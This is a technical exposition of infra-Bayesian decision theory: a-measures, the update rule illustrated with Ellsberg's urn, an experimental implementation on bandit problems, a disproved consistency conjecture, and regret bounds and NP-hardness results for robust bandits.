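λE_μ[f] + b.

The scale represents the probability of past evidence, and the constant represents the value of branches that the evidence has ruled out. If there are n outcomes, the agent can store an a-measure as n + 1 numbers: the n scaled probabilities and the constant.

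An infradistribution is a closed, convex set of a-measures, and its lower expectation of f is the smallest value that any of them gives to f. The set must also be normalised, meaning that constant payoffs of 0 and 1 have lower expectations of 0 and 1 respectively. An ordinary credal set is the special case in which every scale is 1 and every constant is 0. Kosoy and Appel's full definition also includes every a-measure that could be added without changing any lower expectation, and some objects with negative probabilities. These additions make the mathematics tidier, but the agent doesn't need to store them.

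### Updating without abandoning the plan

The infra-Bayesian update has three steps:

1. For each a-measure, keep the scaled probabilities of the outcomes that fit the observation and delete the others.
2. Add to the constant the expected payoff that the deleted outcomes would have contributed under the agent's plan.
3. Subtract one number from all the constants and multiply every a-measure by one factor, chosen so that the set is normalised again.

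Ellsberg's urn, with its 30 red marbles and 60 blue or yellow ones, shows how this works over two steps. As before, the agent holds a bet on "blue or yellow", learns that the marble isn't yellow, and can then switch to "red or yellow". Two distributions generate its credal set, one for an urn with 60 blue marbles and one for an urn with 60 yellow marbles. Both bets pay 1 if the marble is yellow, so step 2 moves the probability of yellow into the constant.

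| Composition | Before: red, blue, yellow | After "not yellow": red, blue | Constant after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sixty are blue | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 1/3, 2/3 | 0 |
| All sixty are yellow | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 1/3, 0 | 2/3 |

Step 3 changes nothing here because the set is already normalised. The bet on "blue or yellow" is now worth 2/3 under the first a-measure and 0 + 2/3 under the second, so its lower expectation is 2/3. The bet on "red or yellow" is worth 1/3 and 1/3 + 2/3, so its lower expectation is 1/3. Both values are the same as before the news, so the agent keeps its original bet. With ordinary conditioning the values would be 0 and 1/3, so the agent would switch.

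The same thing happens in general. Let L be 1 on the outcomes that fit the observation and 0 on the others. Let f be the payoff of the remaining plan, and g the payoff the agent would have received in the excluded branches. After the first two steps, an a-measure values the remaining plan at

λE_μ[Lf] + b + λE_μ[(1 − L)g] = λE_μ[Lf + (1 − L)g] + b.

The right-hand side is the value of the whole plan before the observation. Every a-measure therefore gives each continuation the same value as it did before the observation, so the minimum over the set is also unchanged. Step 3 rescales all these values in the same way, so it can't change their order.

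The result depends on g. Suppose yellow pays 0 instead of 1, so the agent is choosing between a bet on blue alone and a bet on red alone. The constants then stay at 0, and step 3 multiplies everything by 3. The first a-measure becomes 1 for red and 2 for blue, and the second becomes 1 for red and 0 for blue. The bet on blue is now worth 0 and the bet on red is worth 1, so the agent prefers red. The credal set and the evidence are the same as before, and the preference is reversed only because yellow pays a different amount. The agent would also have preferred red before seeing the evidence, when the lower expectations were 0 for blue and 1/3 for red.

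The scales can also affect the choice. Suppose yellow still pays nothing, and the agent can choose between a sure 0.6 and a bet that pays 1 on red and 0.25 on blue. Under ordinary conditioning, the bet is worth 0.5 if all sixty marbles are blue, so the agent takes the 0.6. The infra-Bayesian agent gives that composition more weight because "not yellow" was three times as probable under it. The bet is worth 1.5 under the first a-measure and 1 under the second, while the sure payment is worth 1.8 and 0.6. The agent takes the bet because its worst case is 1, compared with 0.6 for the sure payment. The bet was also the better plan before the observation, when its lower expectation was 1/3 and the sure payment's was 0.2.

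All this requires the agent to know its payoff in branches that did not occur. In the urn this is easy, because the terms of the bet fix the payoff on yellow. In a longer problem the payoff depends on what the agent would have done in those branches, and adamShimi notes that the update doesn't compute it. The ten-step plan described earlier covers 1,023 sequences of readings, and the first reading rules out 511 of them. The agent needs the expected payoff of that half of its plan under every generator, and can then replace the half with one number per generator. The update therefore reduces what the agent has to remember but not the planning it has to do at the start.

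### Why the update adds nothing to the list

The first two steps are linear, so applying them to a mixture of a-measures gives the same mixture of the results. Ordinary conditioning can change the mixture's weights. Step 3 treats every a-measure alike, so it also preserves mixtures. Every member of the new set is then a mixture of the updated generators, apart from a-measures that never affect a lower expectation. An agent with k generators over n outcomes can update by transforming each generator once, which takes about kn operations if it already knows the payoffs in the excluded branches.

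The list can also get shorter. In the version of the urn where yellow pays nothing, the a-measure with 1 for red and 2 for blue is at least as high everywhere as the one with 1 for red and 0 for blue. If payoffs are never negative, the higher one never determines the minimum, so the agent can delete it.

Step 3 fails if every remaining plan has the same lower expectation, which is the infra-Bayesian counterpart of conditioning on an event with probability zero. Suppose the agent learns that the marble is blue, and that red and yellow would have paid nothing. The a-measure for an urn without blue marbles is then zero everywhere, so every plan has a lower expectation of zero and no factor can normalise the set. If red and yellow would have paid 1, the update works, because that a-measure then has a constant of 1 and no longer makes every lower expectation the same.

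### Where the lists can grow

An infra-Bayesian agent can combine its hypotheses in two ways. If it has no basis for assigning them probabilities, it pools their generators and takes the worst case over the combined list. Ten hypotheses with four generators each then give a list of 40. If it has probabilities, it averages the hypotheses. Each member of the average is a mix of one a-measure from each hypothesis, weighted by the hypotheses' probabilities, so the same ten hypotheses can give up to 4^10 = 1,048,576 generators.

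The agent doesn't have to write these out. Let w_i be the weight of hypothesis i. The a-measure from each hypothesis can be chosen independently of the rest, so

min Σ w_i a_i(f) = Σ w_i min a_i(f),

where the minimum on the left is over all combinations and each minimum on the right is over one hypothesis. The agent evaluates 40 a-measures, takes ten separate minima and averages them. Randomised maximin also stays small. The linear program has one guaranteed value for each hypothesis and one constraint for each of the 40 generators, and it maximises the weighted average of the guaranteed values.

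The lists also stay short after updating. The agent applies the first two steps to each hypothesis separately, normalises each one, and then multiplies each weight by the difference between two lower expectations under that hypothesis. Both are for payoffs that equal g outside the observed branch. Inside it, the first payoff is 1 and the second is 0. For a hypothesis with a single distribution, this difference is the probability of the observation, so the rule becomes Bayes' rule.

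For an imprecise hypothesis, the new weight also depends on g. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to the hypothesis that a coin is fair and the hypothesis that its probability of heads is between 0.2 and 0.8. The coin lands heads. If g assigns tails a value of 0, the multipliers are 0.5 and 0.2, and the weight on the fair coin rises to 0.71. If g assigns tails a value of 1, the multipliers are 0.5 and 0.8, and the weight on the fair coin falls to 0.38. The weights therefore aren't ordinary probabilities, because they also reflect how much the observed branch matters to the agent in the worst case.

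When the worst case in a hypothesis can change from round to round, a list of distributions over whole histories grows exponentially with the number of rounds. If the set is rectangular, though, the agent can work backwards from the last round instead of using the list, as in robust planning.

### A working implementation

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues published what they describe as the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian learning agent. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, such as a bandit, where the agent repeatedly chooses between arms that give random rewards. The program stores only the a-measures that can determine a lower expectation. For each arm, it records the number of pulls and rewards, since the order of results doesn't matter. In each round, it computes the lower expectation of every policy on a finite grid, samples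 an action from the best one, and updates its list of a-measures.

In their first experiment, a check of the code, Aryal and colleagues gave the infra-Bayesian agent a single a-measure containing the same prior as a Bayesian agent, and ran both on four two-armed bandits. With matching random seeds, the two agents had identical regret and action probabilities throughout.

In the second experiment, the reward probabilities can change arbitrarily in every round, within 0.3 to 0.7 for the first arm and 0.4 to 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees it an average reward of at least 0.4. It does this even if the first arm has given higher rewards so far, because past rewards don't help predict the next round. In the worst case it loses 0.3 per round relative to the better arm, compared with 0.5 for an agent that always pulls the first. But the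 experiment compares it with Bayesian agents that are certain of one corner of the permitted range. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior over the range would also favour the second arm.

**Newcomb's problem** tests whether the agent can handle an environment that depends on its policy. A transparent box holds $1. An opaque box holds $10 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent takes the opaque box alone with probability p and both boxes otherwise. A predictor with accuracy α reads this policy and predicts that the agent will take one box with probability q = (2α − 1)p + 1 − α. The agent's expected payoff is 10q + 1 − p dollars. With 90 per cent accuracy, always taking one box earns $9 on average and always taking both earns $2. The two policies earn the same on average at 55 per cent accuracy, and the program chose the better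 one both above and below that level.

An agent that follows causal decision theory takes both boxes because its choice can't change what is already in them. The infra-Bayesian agent does better because it evaluates policies, and in its model the prediction depends on the policy. This advantage doesn't come from imprecision, since the agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. An agent with precise probabilities that compared policies in the same way would make the same choice.

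The most informative experiment is the **trap bandit**. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, there is nothing else to learn. If the world is risky, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over which arm is the 0.7 arm, but no prior over whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents below choose the action with the highest expected reward, and regret is measured against the best policy for the true world.

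| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The numbers are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. The expected reward from pulling that arm is 9.6 lower than from pulling the other, so the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulls it once and the badly misspecified Bayesian agent about 64 times. Thompson sampling, a standard way to explore by acting on a random draw from the posterior, hardly helps the misspecified agent, whose median regret is still 595.2.

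In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is 39.6, which corresponds to pulling the worse arm 99 times out of 100. It can't learn from these pulls that the world is safe, because the worse arm behaves the same way in safe and risky worlds.

The advantage in risky worlds also depends on how wrong the Bayesian's prior is. Once a Bayesian knows which arm gives more reward, it compares 0.3 from the safe arm with 0.7 − 10r from the other, where r is its probability that the world is risky, so it avoids the trap when r is above 4 per cent. A designer who was unsure about the risk and gave the Bayesian a prior of 10 per cent would get much the same cautious behaviour.

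Aryal and colleagues note that their program handles only small hypothesis spaces, that it can't plan over several steps, and that their regret bounds are linear, so the guaranteed loss can keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds. The lack of multi-step planning matters most for judging the finite lists, because the infra-Bayesian update is most useful when the agent has to keep to a plan over several observations. The experiments show that the lists work in small problems, but they don't test how much computation is needed to find payoffs in excluded branches.

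### A conjecture about affine infradistributions

*Infra-Bayesian Logic* develops Kosoy's proposal to describe hypotheses by logical axioms instead of lists of generators, and to give more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. The agent would have to discard any list of axioms that contradicts itself, so it would need a fast test for consistency.

In the simplest version of this logic, each symbol stands for a set of distributions. "And" means the intersection of two sets, "or" means all mixtures of their members, and an axiom states that one set lies inside another. Kosoy conjectured that consistency can be decided in polynomial time if the sets are affine infradistributions. These are credal sets defined only by linear equations and the requirement that probabilities be nonnegative. For them, "or" gives the smallest affine set that contains both sets. Ellsberg's urn gives an affine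 set because its only condition is that red has probability 1/3, but the hexagon isn't affine because it needs further inequalities.

The corresponding problem in classical logic is NP-hard. There, a situation that satisfies "x or y" must satisfy x or satisfy y, and an algorithm may have to try both. One reason to hope the problem is easier here is that a distribution can belong to "x or y" by lying between the two sets, without belonging to either.

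Kosoy supported the conjecture with a similar problem about linear subspaces, such as the lines and planes through the origin in ordinary space. "And" is again the intersection, and "or" is the space that two subspaces span together. For any subspaces A and B,

dim(A and B) + dim(A or B) = dim A + dim B.

Kosoy's proposed test assigns each symbol an unknown between 0 and 1, which represents its dimension as a fraction of the whole space's dimension. Each axiom then becomes a linear equation or inequality, and Kosoy conjectured that the axioms are consistent exactly when the resulting linear program has a solution.

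This test can't be correct. *On the consistency problem for modular lattices and related structures* (Herrmann, Tsukamoto and Ziegler, 2016) had already proved that no algorithm can decide consistency for subspaces of finite-dimensional real vector spaces. The proof translates equations about finite groups into equations about subspaces, and no algorithm can decide whether such group equations have a nontrivial solution. The problem is undecidable even with only five unknown subspaces.

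The linear program fails on the Fano plane, which has seven points and seven lines, with three points on each line and exactly one line through every two points. The axioms can require the points and lines to be subspaces with this pattern. Giving each point a share of 1/3 and each line a share of 2/3 satisfies the linear program, because the pattern exists in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. But no nonzero real subspaces fit the pattern, because they would also need 1 + 1 = 0.

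The undecidability result doesn't carry over directly to affine infradistributions. Herrmann and colleagues' proof relies on the modular law, a property of subspaces closely related to the rule about dimensions, and affine infradistributions can violate both. For example, in the triangle of distributions over three outcomes, "a has probability 0.2" and "a has probability 0.6" are parallel segments that never meet, whereas two different planes through the origin in three-dimensional space always share a line.

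*Infra-Bayesian Logic* doesn't settle the conjecture either. It finds that a first-order version of the logic works on finite sets, but finds no satisfactory interpretation for the higher-order version, partly because a slight change in two sets can abruptly change the result of combining them with "and". If one set describes certainty that a position is 0.499 and another describes certainty that it is 0.501, they have no distribution in common. The same is true of any two different positions, however close, but if both positions are 0.5, the sets are identical. A small error in a stored set can therefore turn a consistent description into a contradictory one. The conjecture about affine infradistributions still appears to be open, but without the linear-programming test there is little evidence for it.

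## Learning an unknown credal set by acting

The infra-Bayesian program described above works through a short list of hypotheses. An agent that knows only the kind of constraints its environment obeys has infinitely many hypotheses to consider and must learn by acting which constraints hold. Robust bandits are the simplest version of this problem.

### The game and its benchmark

A robust bandit is a game of T rounds between a learner and an adversary. The learner knows a class of hypotheses, each of which assigns a credal set to every action. Before the first round, the adversary secretly picks one of them as the true hypothesis. Each round then has three steps:

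1. The learner chooses an action.
2. The adversary picks any distribution in that action's credal set.
3. The learner sees an outcome drawn from this distribution and gets a reward, which is a known function of the action and the outcome.

The adversary represents whatever the hypothesis does not specify. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. The robot can describe its own movements fairly well with fixed probabilities, but it can describe the people around it only with a set of distributions, and their behaviour may depend on its earlier actions.

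Let V* be the highest lower expectation of any action under the true hypothesis. This is the most an agent could guarantee per round if it knew the true hypothesis but not the adversary's choices. The learner's regret is T × V* minus its expected total reward.

The older adversarial bandit model makes no assumptions about the rewards and measures regret against the best fixed action in hindsight. In the earlier bandit with changing rewards, a learner that always pulls the second arm can earn 0.3 less per round than the best arm in hindsight. It still has no regret in the robust sense, because V* is 0.4, the average reward this arm guarantees.

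The weaker benchmark makes some problems learnable. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of robust Markov decision processes in which regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the number of steps in an episode. The learner can still benefit from a favourable environment, because several hypotheses can be true of the same environment, and a learner with low regret under all of them earns nearly as much as the most favourable one guarantees.

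When there are few actions, Exp3, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits, is already an efficient learner. It earns nearly as much reward as the best fixed action, which earns at least V* per round on average, and it doesn't need the hypothesis class as input. But it keeps a separate weight for every action, and its regret grows with the square root of the number of actions, so it isn't practical when the actions are points in a high-dimensional space.

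Kosoy and Pathak call a learner efficient if it runs in polynomial time and its regret over T rounds is at most a polynomial in the length of the problem description, multiplied by T raised to a power below 1. Requiring only that the average regret per round shrink to zero would be too weak, because a slow algorithm could qualify by postponing its long computations until they were short relative to the number of rounds played.

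### Learning without a limit on computation

The game comes from Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025). Its main results cover hypotheses described by Z parameters that enter linear constraints on the outcome probabilities. The regret is of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, and doesn't depend on the number of actions or outcomes. Appel and Kosoy reduced the regret's dependence on Z from quadratic to linear.

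The learner predicts using a kind of prediction market. Each hypothesis is a bettor with some wealth. Each round, the algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever the outcome. If the odds kept contradicting the true hypothesis, its bettor would keep winning and eventually have more than the total wealth. That is impossible, so the odds must come to agree with the true hypothesis.

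A prediction can agree with the true hypothesis and still be too optimistic. If the hypothesis guarantees only that an action earns at least 0.7, and the action actually earns 0.8, a prediction of 0.9 agrees with the hypothesis but overestimates the reward. The market therefore includes a pessimistic bettor, who profits whenever the odds overestimate the reward. The learner chooses actions so that it has little regret under every hypothesis close to the current odds, or so that the outcome will help distinguish the hypotheses.

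The market needs a bettor for every hypothesis. For an infinite class, Appel and Kosoy use a finite list that comes within some distance of every hypothesis. Their bound on the length of this list is exponential in Z. With ten parameters, a distance of 0.1 and the most favourable values of the other constants, the bound is about 10^39.

Neither paper gives an efficient algorithm. In *linear infra bayesian bandits*, a post about the thesis, Kosoy guessed that the linear case lacked one "just because nobody got around to solving it". The guess was right for one special case but wrong for the general setting.

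### Balls and unknown equations

Kosoy and Pathak's October 2026 paper is mainly about the special case. An action x is a point in a ball, and so is an outcome y. The reward is a·x + b·y for known vectors a and b. The true hypothesis is a system of linear equations, Cy + Bx + d = 0, whose coefficients the learner doesn't know. After the learner plays x, the adversary can choose any distribution of outcomes whose mean satisfies the equations.

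For example, let the action be a number x between −1 and 1, and the outcome a point (y₁, y₂) in a disc of radius 1. The reward is y₂, and the unknown equation is y₁ = 0.6x. If the learner plays 0, the mean can be anywhere on the disc's vertical diameter, so the adversary can make the expected reward −1. If the learner plays 1, y₁ must average 0.6, so the lowest possible average of y₂ is −0.8. In general, playing x guarantees an expected reward of at least −√(1 − 0.36x²), so the best actions are 1 and −1, and V* = −0.8.

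The hypothesis must also satisfy a transversality condition, under which the lines or planes of solutions may not come too close to being tangent to the ball. A number S between 0 and 1 measures the margin. Near tangency, a small error in the equation can cause a much larger error in the guaranteed reward. Suppose the true equation were y₁ = x. Playing 1 would then leave (1, 0), at the edge of the disc, as the only possible mean, and would guarantee a reward of 0. A learner that estimated the coefficient as 0.99 would think the reward could be as low as −0.14, an error fourteen times larger than the 0.01 error in the coefficient.

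### Learning with blocks and an ellipsoid

Kosoy and Pathak's first learner combines each action and outcome into one vector, w = (1, x, y). The true equations are linear in w, so all the vectors that satisfy them lie in one subspace. If the learner could observe the mean outcome exactly, it would only need to collect vectors until they spanned the part of this subspace that the adversary uses. Three vectors are enough in the example.

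Because outcomes are noisy, the learner plays the same action for a block of n rounds and averages the results, which leaves an error of about 1/√n. It records what it has learned as an ellipsoid, which starts as a tiny ball around the origin. At the start of each block, it treats an outcome y as possible for an action x if (1, x, y) lies in the ellipsoid. It then chooses an action as follows:

- If some action has no possible outcome, it plays that action to learn about it.
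- Otherwise, it plays the action with the highest worst-case reward over its possible outcomes.

If the block's average falls outside the ellipsoid, the learner stretches the ellipsoid to include it.

Suppose the example has no noise and the adversary always picks the worst permitted mean. Playing 1 gives (0.6, −0.8), playing 0 gives (0, −1) and playing −1 gives (−0.6, −0.8). Each result is new, so each stretches the ellipsoid. After these three blocks, every action has a possible outcome. The worst predicted reward is −0.8 for actions 1 and −1 and lower for all others, so the learner plays 1 or −1 from then on.

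The learner chooses its action optimistically, because the ellipsoid covers only what the adversary has done so far and may leave out options that are worse for the learner. If the average stays inside the ellipsoid, the learner earned at least V* per round, less an error of about 1/√n. If the average falls outside, the learner may have lost a lot during the block, but it can now stretch the ellipsoid to cover what it saw. Each stretch increases the ellipsoid's volume by more than 40 per cent, so the number of stretches grows only with log n.

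Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total regret is about n from the informative blocks plus T/√n from the rest. The best block length is n = T^(2/3), which gives regret of the same order. With a million rounds, that is 100 blocks of 10,000 rounds and a regret of around 10,000.

### Stopping a block early

An informative block is expensive because the learner finishes it even when the first few outcomes already show that something is wrong. Kosoy and Pathak's second learner can stop at any time. It replaces the sharp boundary of the ellipsoid with a penalty p(x, y), the squared length of w measured in units in which the ellipsoid has radius 1. The score of an action is the minimum of

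reward + λ × p(x, y)

over every outcome y in the ball. A bad outcome therefore lowers the score by less if it is unlike anything the adversary has done before.

The proof starts by showing that, with high probability, no outcome's reward falls short of its action's guaranteed value by more than c√p, where c is a constant up to logarithmic factors. For any λ,

c√p ≤ λp + c²/(4λ),

so every action's score is at least its guaranteed value minus c²/(4λ). The learner plays the action with the highest score. If its average outcome over n rounds has penalty p, its regret for those rounds is therefore at most λnp + nc²/(4λ).

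The learner can calculate np after every round, and it ends the block and stretches the ellipsoid as soon as np reaches 1. The last outcome can't push np above 4, so the first part of the regret is at most 4λ per block, however long the block is. The number of blocks grows only with log T, and the second part adds up to Tc²/(4λ). Setting λ to √T makes the total regret of order √T, or around 1,000 for a million rounds. Kosoy and Pathak proved the T^(2/3) bound mostly themselves, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used their notes to improve it to √T.

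No learner can achieve regret that grows more slowly than √T in general, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case of this setting and their regret is known to grow at least this fast. In a linear bandit, the outcome is a single number whose mean is a fixed linear function of the action.

The constants are large, however. With ten dimensions each for actions and outcomes, S = 1/2 and b of length 1, Kosoy and Pathak's bound exceeds the largest possible loss until more than 10^15 rounds have passed. The learner may do much better in practice, but they report no experiments.

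### Why choosing an action takes polynomial time

To pick an action, the learner has to maximise a score that is itself a minimum over outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak use duality to turn the minimum into a maximum, much as a dual proof replaces the search for a worst distribution with a search for the best guarantee. If V is the matrix that describes the ellipsoid, the penalty can be written as

λp = max over z of [z·w − zᵀVz/(4λ)].

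The score is now a minimum over y of a maximum over z. The expression is linear in y and concave in z, so a standard minimax theorem allows the two steps to change places. The minimum over y then has a simple formula, because the lowest value of a linear function over a ball of radius 1 is minus the length of its coefficient vector. Splitting z into z₀, z_X and z_D to match the parts of w, the learner has to maximise

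a·x + z₀ + z_X·x − |b + z_D| − zᵀVz/(4λ)

over x and z together.

This kind of problem is still not easy, because the product z_X·x can create local maxima that aren't global. But after replacing the length |b + z_D| with a new unknown, Kosoy and Pathak get a quadratic program with only six quadratic constraints, however many dimensions the actions and outcomes have. Daniel Bienstock proved in 2016 that such programs can be solved to within any error ε in time polynomial in the input length and log(1/ε), if the number of constraints is fixed and one of them confines the unknowns to an ellipsoid. An error of 1/T per round adds at most 1 to the total regret over T rounds.

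The ball matters here because a single quadratic constraint defines it in any dimension. A simplex with a thousand corners needs a thousand inequalities, so Bienstock's theorem doesn't apply to it.

### Learning is at least as hard as planning

Kosoy and Pathak also show that small changes to this setting make efficient learning impossible, under standard assumptions about NP-hard problems.

| Actions | Outcomes | Constraints | Efficient learner |
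|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | Linear | yes |
| Simplex | Ball | Linear | yes, Exp3 on the corners |
| Ball | Simplex | Linear | no |
| Polytope | Ball | Linear | no |
| Ball | Ball | Trilinear | no |

All three negative results start from planning, the problem of finding the best action when the true hypothesis is known. A planner could use an efficient learner to solve this problem. It would simulate the game and play the adversary, answering each of the learner's actions with the worst permitted outcome, and then return the action from a randomly chosen round.

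The average gap between V* and the guaranteed values of the learner's actions equals the regret divided by T. For example, if the regret is at most 100√T, the average gap after 100 million rounds is at most 0.01. A randomly chosen round then has at most a one-third chance of a gap above 0.03. The simulation takes polynomial time if the planner can quickly find the worst outcome for a given action. So if even approximate planning is NP-hard, an efficient learner would give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP.

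### How a simplex of outcomes encodes MAX-CUT

MAX-CUT is the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Kosoy and Pathak turn a graph with n vertices and m edges into a planning problem with 2n + 1 outcomes: a plus and a minus for each vertex, and one neutral outcome. These outcomes are the corners of the simplex, and a mean outcome is a probability distribution over them. The reward is 0 for the neutral outcome and 1 for any other.

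An action assigns a flow to every edge, where a negative number means a flow in the opposite direction. The squares of the flows add up to at most 1, so the actions fill a ball. Under the hypothesis, the probability of plus at each vertex exceeds the probability of minus by γ times the net flow into that vertex, where γ is a small positive number.

To make the neutral outcome as probable as possible, the adversary gives each vertex the smallest total probability that the equation allows, which is γ times the size of the net flow. The guaranteed reward of an action is the sum of these amounts over all vertices.

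The connection with cuts comes from splitting the vertices into two groups, those with a positive net inflow and the rest. Flows within a group cancel out of the sum, and a flow between the groups counts twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives. The guaranteed reward is therefore 2γ times the net flow between the groups. If k edges join the groups, this flow is at most √k, which the agent reaches by sending 1/√k along each of them. So the best guaranteed reward is 2γ√k, where k is the size of the largest cut.

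The table shows some actions for a triangle with vertices 1, 2 and 3 and γ = 1/18, the value that the proof uses for this graph.

| Flows | Net flows into 1, 2, 3 | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 from 1 to 2 | −1, 1, 0 | 0.111 |
| 0.577 from 1 to 2, from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 3 | −1.155, 0, 1.155 | 0.128 |
| 0.707 from 1 to 2 and from 1 to 3 | −1.414, 0.707, 0.707 | 0.157 |

The last action is the best possible, so the largest cut has two edges. A cut with all three edges would have given 0.192. The differences shrink as graphs get larger, but only polynomially, so a planner with polynomially small error would still solve MAX-CUT.

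An agent could plan quickly in these problems if it only had to secure a fixed share of V*, but its regret would keep growing in proportion to T. Michel Goemans and David Williamson showed in 1995 how to find, in polynomial time, a cut with at least 87.8 per cent of the maximum number of edges. Such a cut gives an action with about 94 per cent of the best guaranteed reward.

### Polytopes of actions and trilinear constraints

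Planning is also hard if the outcomes fill a ball but the actions fill a cube. In Kosoy and Pathak's proof, an action assigns each vertex of a graph a number between −1 and 1. For each edge, the hypothesis sets one coordinate of the mean outcome to γ times the difference between the numbers at its ends. The reward is another coordinate. As in the disc example, the larger the fixed coordinates are in absolute value, the less room the adversary has to lower the reward, so the best action maximizes the sum of the squared differences. The maximum is reached at a corner of the cube, where every vertex has 1 or −1. Each edge between the two groups then contributes 4 to the sum and every other edge contributes 0, so finding the best action again means finding the largest cut.

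A simplex of actions is easy because it has few corners. The adversary can answer a mixture of two actions with the same mixture of their worst outcomes, so an action in the interior never guarantees more than playing the corners at random. The learner can therefore run Exp3 on the corners alone. This is impractical for a cube, which has few faces but exponentially many corners.

In the last variation, actions and outcomes both fill balls, but the action can also change the coefficients of the outcome in the constraints. The constraints are then trilinear, meaning that they multiply an action coordinate, a hypothesis parameter and an outcome coordinate. In the proof, the constraints permit only one mean for each action. They make some of its coordinates proportional to the numbers q₁, q₂ and so on that describe the action, others to products of two of these numbers, and others to products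 of three. A reward linear in the outcome can then be any cubic polynomial made of these terms, and maximising such polynomials is NP-hard because the size of a graph's largest clique (a group of vertices that are all joined to each other) can be computed from the maximum.

The adversary can't affect the expected reward in that example, so the difficulty doesn't come from imprecision. But trilinear constraints are a special case of the constraints in Kosoy's original paper, so no learner can be efficient on the whole class for which the √T bound holds unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm.

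### When planning is easy but learning is hard

Learning can be slow even when planning is fast. In Kosoy and Pathak's example, an outcome assigns each pair of n people a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means they are friends. Each hypothesis is that a particular group of k people are all friends with each other, and it doesn't constrain the other pairs. The learner chooses a group of k people, and its reward is the share of pairs in that group who are friends.

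If the learner knows the hypothesis, planning is trivial, since choosing the named group guarantees a reward of 1. Suppose the adversary shows the same network of friendships in every round, and this network contains a group of k mutual friends. The outcomes are consistent with the hypothesis that names this group, so V* is 1. Choosing a group of k people who are not all friends lowers the reward by at least 1/45 per round when k = 10, because at least one friendship is missing. A learner with low regret must therefore soon choose a group of k mutual friends, and finding one is the NP-hard clique problem.

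The first outcome shows the whole network, so the learner has enough data. Given unlimited time, it could check every group and have no regret from the second round on. But learning is hard here because the learner has to find a hypothesis that fits the observations, and 100 people form about 17 trillion groups of ten.

### Smooth sets and finite lists

The problem whose credal sets have finitely many extreme points is the harder one here, the reverse of what the earlier tasks might suggest. In the efficient case, the permitted means for an action form a slice of a ball, which has infinitely many extreme points if it has two or more dimensions. In the MAX-CUT problem, each action's credal set is a polytope with only n + 1 extreme points. After satisfying the equations, the adversary can only divide the remaining probability between the neutral outcome and, for each vertex, equal shares of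 plus and minus. Finding the worst case for one action is a linear program in any problem of this type, and in the MAX-CUT problem it takes only a short sum. The hard part is comparing infinitely many actions, because the extreme points move as the action changes.

A short list of the actions, or of the corners of the action set, is more useful because it lets the agent use Exp3 whatever the credal sets look like. A short list of inequalities doesn't help in the same way, as the cube shows.

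An agent with finitely many outcomes could try to use the efficient learner by enclosing the simplex in a ball. The ball is an outer approximation, so the guarantee remains valid as long as the equations still satisfy the transversality condition. But the ball includes points with negative "probabilities". For a bet that pays 1 on one particular outcome, the lowest value over the simplex is 0. Over the smallest ball containing the simplex, it is −1/3 with three outcomes and −0.98 with a hundred. The equations rule out some of these points, but the guarantee may still be too low to be useful unless the equations leave the adversary little freedom.

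### Remaining restrictions

Smooth sets also have a drawback, which is the transversality condition. In a polytope, a small error in a linear equation moves the set of permitted means by at most a proportional amount, so tangency doesn't cause the sudden loss of accuracy seen in the disc. With balls, the designer has to rule out near-tangent hypotheses in advance, and the regret bound grows with 1/S².

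The hypotheses also consist only of equations. They can specify that a quantity has a mean of 0.4, or that it depends linearly on the action, but they can't directly specify that its mean lies between 0.3 and 0.6. The reward is linear, so it depends on the adversary's distribution only through the mean, whereas a penalty for crossing a sharp threshold would also depend on how the outcomes are spread around that mean.

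A robust bandit has no states, so an action affects later rounds only through what the learner and the adversary remember. Appel and Kosoy handle problems with states by treating a whole plan for an episode as one action. With S now denoting the number of states, they prove a regret bound of order H√(S³AT) for A actions and T episodes of H steps each. An earlier bound by Tian and colleagues grows as T^(2/3). But even with ten states, two actions and five steps, there are 2^50 deterministic plans, and Appel and Kosoy left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order √T.

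They do cite a polynomial-time algorithm with regret of this order for two-player games, but it requires the learner to see the opponent's moves. In a robust problem, the learner would have to see which distribution the adversary chose, but the learner normally sees only one outcome drawn from that distribution.
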